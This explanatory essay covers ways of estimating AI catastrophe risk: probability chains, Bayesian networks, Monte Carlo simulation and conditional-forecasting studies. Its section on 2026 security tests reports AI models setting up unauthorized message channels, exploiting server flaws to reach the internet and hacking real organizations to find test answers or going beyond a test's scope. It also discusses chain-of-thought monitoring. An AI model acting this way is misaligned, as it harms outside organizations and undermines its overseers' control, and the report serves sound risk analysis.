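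They should also consider why ordinary training would have failed. If the systems were deceptive, the next two protections would probably be weaker. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, would triple the total to 7.8%. But if ordinary training failed in an obvious way, near misses might be common, and the 60% estimate for shutdown could be too low.

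Harms thinks the main disagreement is about whether today's models are aligned. In Harms's account, Bentham's Bulldog thinks models such as Anthropic's Claude are already aligned, and the danger is that future ones won't be. Harms thinks no existing model is aligned, and that they mostly seem friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Changing the number of stages wouldn't settle that disagreement.

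## Do larger probability models handle dependence better than a single chain?

A chain like Carlsmith's does not separately represent a cause that affects several premises, such as competition between developers. Larger models can include such a cause explicitly, but some only repeat the chain's multiplication thousands of times.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event is a node and an arrow from one node to another means the first event directly influences the second. Each node has a table that lists the event's conditional probability for every combination of outcomes of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it. A node with no parents has a single marginal probability.

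The probability of a complete set of outcomes is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. This is the chain rule, simplified because each event's probability depends only on its parents instead of on everything that came before.

For example, suppose that a race between developers makes failures of alignment and governance more likely, and that oversight depends on whether alignment has failed. These numbers are invented:

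| Event | Parent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are racing | none | 0.5 |
| Alignment fails | race | 0.6 with a race, 0.2 without |
| Oversight fails | alignment | 0.6 if alignment has failed, 0.1 if not |
| Governance fails | race | 0.8 with a race, 0.2 without |

The three layers still fail 40%, 30% and 50% of the time overall. The chance that all three fail is:

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.156

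The chance that all three layers fail is 15.6%, compared with the naive product of 6%. A chain would give the same answer if the forecaster used the right conditional probabilities, which are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.65. But few people could guess that governance fails 65% of the time once the other two layers have failed. With the network, a forecaster can calculate that figure from simpler judgments.

This network needs only seven numbers because it leaves out some arrows, while a full tree for four events needs 15. Each missing arrow is an assumption. There is no arrow from alignment to governance, for example, so the assumption is that an obvious alignment failure would not make lawmakers more likely to act. The earlier hidden-state model is also a small Bayesian network, with arrows only from the hidden state to each layer.

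### Monte Carlo simulation

Forecasters who are unsure of the numbers in a chain or network can use Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random draws described earlier, to get a range of answers instead of a single one.

The result depends on whether the program draws the numbers together or separately. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist seem equally likely to be right. The pessimist gives the failure rates from the earlier hard world (0.7, 0.55 and 0.8), and the optimist gives those from the easy world (0.1, 0.05 and 0.2). If the program picks one forecaster in each run and uses all three of that person's numbers, the average result is 15.45%, as before. If it picks a forecaster separately for each layer, the eight equally likely combinations average 6%. Only one run in eight then uses all of the pessimist's numbers, instead of one in two, and adding more runs wouldn't correct this.

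### Bates's 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, held an essay contest that invited challenges to its estimates of AI risk. Alex Bates's entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied a Monte Carlo simulation to a version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates assumed that AGI would be invented and added a question to exclude cases where someone deliberately uses it to cause a catastrophe. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave probabilities for six steps.

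In each run, the program picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. Bates ran it 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarized the results with their geometric mean, 1.6%.

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Bates applied it to the odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and then converted the answer back to a probability. When most results are low and a few are high, this gives a much lower figure than the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65% for the same simulation.

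The arithmetic mean is the right probability to use when making decisions. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, one with a 1% risk of disaster and the other with a 50% risk. The overall chance of disaster is the arithmetic mean, 25.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Insurance that costs $15 and pays $100 after a disaster would look like a bad deal at 9%, but the buyer would gain $10.50 on average. If the safer world had no risk, the geometric mean would be zero, even though the overall chance of disaster would still be 25%.

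Reasonable arguments support using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions about one event. Bates thought either average was defensible here, and that the spread of results mattered more. If the risk might be either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which, because the two cases call for different policies. But the survey doesn't measure that spread, because someone who thinks the risk is 50% whatever we learn and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%.

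Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilizations. The method suits that question better because the average estimate of the number of civilizations can be huge even if there is a good chance that we are alone, so the low end of the range matters more than the average. In Bates's simulation, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is the average of the results.

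### Did Bates draw the inputs independently?

Bates drew each answer separately, so a run would use one person's answers to all six questions only about once in 130 million times. The essay concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In a discussion with readers, Bates also gave the results with each person's answers kept together:

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
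|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, although the columns aren't perfectly comparable because some people skipped questions. Bates accepted that mixing answers across people might have lowered the result considerably, but didn't think this undermined the main conclusion, given how large the uncertainty already was.

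The geometric mean hides much of the effect of dependence. For the pessimist and optimist above, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 6% to 15.45%, but raises the geometric mean of the odds only from 1.8% to 2.1%.

Bates contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, which came from averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the six averages. The comparison exaggerates the effect of allowing for uncertainty, which appears to cut the risk by more than nine tenths. The six averages were geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers close to 100%. Multiplying the arithmetic means instead gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's arithmetic mean. With independent draws the two should match, apart from random variation and the skipped questions, so the simulation added nothing to the estimate of the overall probability.

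The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in an Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### A software version of Carlsmith's argument

In 2023 a team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or load those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of long-range predictions about technology. The model has about 150 parts, but its core is still a product of six probabilities.

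The model handles the reviewers' disagreement in two ways. One option multiplies each reviewer's own six answers and lists the products, which keeps each reviewer's answers together. The other fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, draws from the six distributions separately, and multiplies the draws. A single run can then combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment. The team acknowledged that the estimates were probably correlated and that the model could not represent this.

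The team also explained why results like Bates's are misleading. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, they increased the uncertainty about each premise. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. The reason is a standard formula for the average of a product:

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + covariance of X and Y

If the probabilities of the premises are drawn independently, their covariance is zero, so extra uncertainty doesn't change the mean risk as long as the average for each premise stays the same. The median falls because a few very high results balance many low ones. If the model instead required several things to go right for survival, more uncertainty would raise the median risk. Being less sure of the premises therefore doesn't by itself raise or lower the actual risk.

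The model leaves out the covariance, but we can see its effect in the reviewers' published answers. Nine of them gave all six probabilities. If we multiply each reviewer's own probabilities and average the nine products, the result is 11.2%. If we mix answers from different reviewers, the average is 5.6%. This calculation isn't in the team's article. The 11.2% isn't a reliable estimate of the risk, because Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers account for nearly three quarters of it.

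Whether to keep each reviewer's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If the reviewers have different theories about AI, and one of those theories may be right, each reviewer's answers should stay together. If some reviewers tend to give high or low numbers, averaging the answers to each question first could cancel out some of that bias.

### Pilditch's network

Pilditch, an expert on modelling complex inferences but not on AI, built a Bayesian network for the Future Fund's contest. It has 11 events, and Pilditch set the probabilities of the first five directly:

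| Event | Parents | Entries in its table |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI is feasible and affordable | none (65% by 2070) | 1 |
| A workable design exists | none (65%) | 1 |
| The people deploying the AGI can't see its dangerous features | none (50%) | 1 |
| The system it operates in could be used to cause a catastrophe | none (20%) | 1 |
| The people deploying it don't understand that system | none (40%) | 1 |
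| The AGI has misaligned goals | design, poor understanding | 4 |
| It can escape human control | design, poor understanding | 4 |
| It has enough power to cause a catastrophe | design, vulnerable system | 4 |
| People have an incentive to build and deploy it | unseen dangers, goals, escape, power | 16 |
| Someone builds it | feasibility, design, incentive | 8 |
| It causes a catastrophe | goals, escape, power, incentive, building | 32 |

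Pilditch also gave most of the numbers a margin of uncertainty and drew 10,000 samples for each date. The estimated chance of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. If AGI exists by the given date, these estimates rise to 5.32% and 11.22%. The 5.32% is 1.68% divided by 31.55%, the network's estimated chance of AGI by 2070, because the model allows no catastrophe without AGI.

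Unlike the other two models, this one includes dependence in its structure. A catastrophe requires that someone builds an AGI, that its goals are misaligned, that it can escape control, and that it has enough power. With Pilditch's central values, multiplying the separate chances of these four conditions gives about 0.8%. In the network, the chance that all four hold is about 2.7%, higher mainly because they all depend on a workable design.

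The network also includes a connection that lowers the risk. Pilditch gives an 80% chance of an incentive to deploy a misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful AGI if people can't see the danger, but 1% if they can. The average is about 40%. Carlsmith's chain can't show this connection directly, because its premise about incentives comes before the one about alignment.

Pilditch's model is missing an important arrow between "AGI is feasible and affordable" and "a workable design exists". It treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. But progress in AI makes both more likely, and Carlsmith's 65% was already the chance that building such systems would be both possible and affordable. If the two events always happened together, the estimate for 2070 would be about 2.6% instead of 1.68%.

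The 20% estimate for a vulnerable system matters even more. Pilditch called for more research on it because there were arguments for a wide range of values. Raising it to 60% would triple the estimated risk to about 5%.

### Newer networks for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each network uses the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, and the harm from each success to estimate the expected economic damage per year. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher if attackers used the leading AI systems of the time than if they used little or no AI.

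Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios, and the team also used language models as simulated experts to get estimates on a larger scale. The simulation runs through all the factors for one expert at a time, then combines the results. This avoids Bates's problem of mixing different people's answers. But keeping each expert's answers together captures only the disagreement between experts. If an expert is unsure about something that affects several factors, such as how quickly defenders will adapt, the model also has to link those factors within that expert's own estimates.

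Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The models also cover attacks by people who misuse AI, so we can't tell from the results how often alignment, oversight and governance would fail together.

### Is the extra structure worth the extra numbers?

An event with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ conditional probabilities, so each new parent doubles the size of its table. Of the 73 entries in Pilditch's network, 43 must logically be zero, such as the chance that an AGI causes a catastrophe if nobody has built one. That leaves 30. A full tree for 11 events would need 2,047 numbers, but Carlsmith needed only six.

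Many of the 30 are answers to questions that few people have considered, such as how likely people are to want an AGI that has acceptable goals and enough power to cause a catastrophe, but that they know they couldn't control. Pilditch says 30%, and describes the numbers for incentives as speculative. Jackson and colleagues say that the main limits on Bayesian networks include the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts and the computing power that large networks need. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using such networks to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, but says that a robust one would need many variables.

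A common way to reduce the work, called a noisy-OR, assumes that each parent has its own separate chance of causing the event, so five parents need five numbers instead of 32. But this rules out causes that are dangerous only in combination, and the catastrophe in Pilditch's model requires several conditions at once.

Some extra arrows change the answer too little to be worth including. In Pilditch's network, the people deploying an AGI might not understand the system it operates in, which makes both misaligned goals and escape from control more likely. Given a workable design, the chance of both problems is 47.2%. If each problem kept the same overall probability but the two no longer shared this cause, the chance of both would be 46.2%. Including the shared cause requires three extra judgments and changes the answer by one percentage point. In the small network at the start of this section,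 including the race between developers also requires three extra judgments, but it raises the chance that all three layers fail from 12% to 15.6%.

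## How should one new event change several branches at once?

News about AI usually affects more than one branch of a tree. If a company discovers that its model has been hiding its goals, a forecaster should raise the probabilities that alignment and oversight fail, and perhaps also that governance fails if the company had rushed the model out to beat a rival. Changing the three probabilities separately ignores how they are connected.

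In the hidden-state model with a hard and an easy world, the forecaster updates the chance of each world first. Each starts at 50%, and all three layers fail 30.8% of the time in the hard world and 0.1% in the easy one. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely in the hard world. Bayes' rule weights each world by how likely the event was there, so the probability of the hard world rises to:

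(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

All the other numbers follow from that one:

| | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Hard world | 50% | 75% |
| Alignment fails | 40% | 55% |
| Oversight fails | 30% | 42.5% |
| Governance fails | 50% | 65% |
| Naive product | 6% | 15.2% |
| **All three fail** | 15.45% | 23.1% |

A forecaster who updates the three marginal probabilities correctly and then multiplies them gets 15.2%, which is lower than the true risk before the event. The forecaster also overreacts to the event, because the product rises to 2.5 times its earlier value while the true risk rises to only 1.5 times.

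With conditional probabilities, most of the change is in the first branch. The chain was 0.4 × 0.4875 × 0.792 before the event and is 0.55 × 0.527 × 0.797 afterward. The last two numbers change little because they are conditional on alignment having failed, which makes the hard world very likely with or without the news. Raising the governance number by 30%, the amount its marginal probability rose, would give a probability above 1.

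It also matters if the event doesn't happen. Suppose it had a 60% chance in the hard world and a 20% chance in the easy one, or 40% overall. If it fails to happen, the hard world falls to one in three, and the chance that all three layers fail drops to 10.3%. The two possible answers must average out to the original estimate:

0.4 × 0.2313 + 0.6 × 0.1033 = 0.1545

This is the law of total probability. If one answer would make a forecaster more worried, the other has to make them less worried.

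### Which events would change a forecast most?

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the most informative events for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One resolves as "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that an APS system exists.

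They ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event. The formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability, q, is from the old one, p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The event in the running example has a 40% chance of happening, and would move the risk from 15.45% to 23.1% if it happened and to 10.3% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 2, the two values of D are about 0.029 and 0.016, so the value of information is 0.4 × 0.029 + 0.6 × 0.016, or about 0.021. This is about 3.4% of the maximum, 0.621, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

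Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They also judged popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025; a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = .10).

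Eleven experts, who were much more worried about AI, answered some of the same questions. The risk columns show the average factor by which a "yes" would multiply a person's estimate of the chance of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Risk | Share of maximum VOI | Experts: chance | Risk | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, bank accounts or similar, by 2030 | 16% | × 13.4 | 3.6% | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |
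| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 32% | × 3.2 | 1.0% | 66% | × 1.1 | 0.9% |
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power, by 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate, by 2050 | 6% | × 23.2 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| No aligned, broadly capable AI exists by 2070 | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |

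One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6% in the first row. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total risk therefore depended on the event. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The comparison with popular questions also relied on superforecasters who were all skeptical of AI risk, and the websites hadn't chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. More importantly, the study measured how much people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their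 estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes were bigger than most of the questions would have caused. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether they came from recent events or from the exercise itself.

In the follow-up, seven superforecasters estimated the risk under every combination of four events: the first, third and fourth in the table, plus experts agreeing that a cheap, extinction-level pathogen is feasible. If all four happened, their average risk would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the separate factors from the main survey gives about 1,400, which would raise the group's average risk of 0.25% well past 100%. The comparison is rough, because a few extreme answers inflate the separate factors and the group's average had risen to 0.94% by the time of the follow-up. But we would expect much of the gap if the four events are evidence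 for the same underlying danger.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

The law of total probability can catch mistakes in conditional forecasts. Suppose someone puts extinction at 5%, an event at 40%, and extinction given the event at 20%. The chance that both happen would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, which is more than the 5% they gave for extinction overall. The superforecasters in the survey often made this mistake at first and were asked to revise any answers that failed the check.

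Prediction markets can fail this check too. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 and 13% if they don't. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave the shutdown a 66% chance. Together, these figures imply a 34% chance of extinction. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave a 34% chance that AI would shut people out of voting, travel or bank accounts, and the same calculation for that event implies a 17% chance of extinction. A third pair of forecasts, which depends on revenue from AI, puts extinction at 13% for "yes" and 5% for "no", so it can't imply more than 13%. All three pairs should imply the same chance, so they can't all be right. Only two people had traded in the conditional market, so the mismatch illustrates the check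 better than it shows what forecasters believe.

Failing the check can be useful to the forecaster. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of someone who starts with a 10% forecast, thinks through a related event, and finds that their conditional forecasts imply 13%. The essay treats the mismatch as information, because thinking about the event changed the person's mind. That makes sense for discovering what someone believes, but the mismatch can distort the ranking of events. If this person's forecast were 13% whether or not the event happened, the event would be irrelevant, yet the formula would still give it a positive value because both conditional forecasts differ from 10%.

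### Events that divide the worried from the skeptical

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration in 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks looking for events that would bring their forecasts closer. The worried participants were all domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

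One of the best events they found was a finding by METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if this happened by 2030, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. But the participants expected that learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point.

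The two groups were mostly watching different branches. The worried group would have learned most from events concerning alignment and alignment research, and the skeptics from seeing lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities, but these would have changed few minds. The groups disagreed less about the longer term. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

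Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. If the peers are reacting to the same news, a forecaster could count it twice, once directly and again through their reactions. The institute didn't ask how the events were correlated, so its results don't show how anyone would respond if several happened together.

### When an event moves branches in opposite directions

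A serious AI accident is evidence that alignment is hard, but it can also lead governments to regulate. The hidden-state model as it stands accounts only for the accident as evidence. It would raise the chance that governance fails, since a world with accidents is probably one where developers are racing. To include the political reaction, a forecaster has to update the chance of each world and then change the failure rates within it.

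Suppose an accident raises the hard world to 75%, as before, and the public reaction cuts governance's failure rate from 0.8 to 0.6 in the hard world and from 0.2 to 0.1 in the easy one. The chance that all three layers fail is:

(0.75 × 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.173

Governance now fails 47.5% of the time, down from 50% before the accident, but the total risk has still risen from 15.45% to 17.3% because alignment and oversight are now more likely to fail. To bring the total back to 15.45%, the reaction to the accident would have to cut governance's failure rate in the hard world to about 53%.

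A forecaster who expected the accident should already have allowed for some of its effects. If it had a 60% chance in the hard world and would cut governance's failure rate there to 0.6, the original rate couldn't have been 0.8. Even if governance always failed without an accident, the average would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. Because an accident can make governance less likely to fail, preventing one can raise the risk, as in the earlier case where preventing an accident also prevented a ban.

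Some of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed combined the accident with the response to it. One named a major disaster that leads the US, China and other countries to cooperate on alignment, and another named lethal accidents followed by an inadequate response. On Manifold, the same two traders put extinction at 66% if an AI catastrophe gets an inadequate response and at 4% if the response is adequate. A forecaster who asks only about the accident averages over both kinds of response. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response would be inadequate.

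### The security tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a research model were supposed to work separately but set up a message board inside a software server. They used flaws in the server to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Some copies refused to take part.

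Anthropic's Claude models had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a separate incident after deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

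These incidents are evidence about more than one branch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The evidence about alignment is indirect, because the models seem to have been trying to pass tests rather than to cause a catastrophe.

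The evidence on oversight is mixed. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant these findings were. OpenAI also hadn't applied its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that the method was good but not in use, although the result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had already studied the incident.

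The response may have made later failures less likely. OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on AI. But those calls have no legal force, and a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

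An example with invented numbers shows how these effects could cancel out. Suppose the break-ins were three times as likely in the hard world, but the finding about monitors was twice as likely in the easy one, where systems are simple to inspect. If the two pieces of evidence are independent within each world, the odds of the hard world are 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the chance that all three layers fail is 18.5%. If better monitoring then cuts oversight's failure rate in the hard world from 0.55 to 0.45, the risk falls to 15.2%, slightly below its level before either piece of evidence. A forecaster who doubts that the new monitoring will last should stay closer to 18.5%.

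Incidents that share a cause are not independent evidence. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests from one outside partner and involved the same kind of configuration error. If a forecaster started from even odds and counted each incident as independently three times as likely in the hard world, the odds of that world would reach 81 to 1, or almost 99%, instead of the 75% that comes from counting the four as one event.

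The developers had also deliberately turned off some safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often alignment and oversight fail together in ordinary use. In a later test, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT, rather than the research environment, could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

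### Have any of the study's questions come true?

The answer to the question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI already appears to be yes, 24 years before the deadline. A yes requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after the system does something on a list of behaviors, which includes hacking on its own initiative. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI didn't give the model's cost, but the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's leading models at the time, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million.

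Before the incidents, the estimated chance of the event happening by 2050 was 66% on Manifold and 70% on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, where only 12 people had made a forecast. If the people in the study update as they said they would, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rises from 0.25% to about 0.6%, and the experts' from 16.8% to about 24%. The gap between the two groups grows from about 17 percentage points to 23.

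They may have good reasons to update by a different amount. Their answers covered a shutdown at any time before 2050, and one as early as 2026 might be more alarming. But some of them may have pictured something worse than a model cheating on a test.

The question about deceptive behavior has come close to resolving as "yes." It would do so if, for example, an investigation reported that a leading developer's AI may have deceived its developers or concealed something from them. The OpenAI agents passed messages through channels they weren't supposed to use, but OpenAI describes this as unauthorized communication, not deception. If a judge counted the incident as a "yes," it would settle two of the study's questions at once. A superforecaster who then multiplied the two average factors, 2.4 and 3.2, would raise the risk almost eightfold and count much of the same evidence twice.
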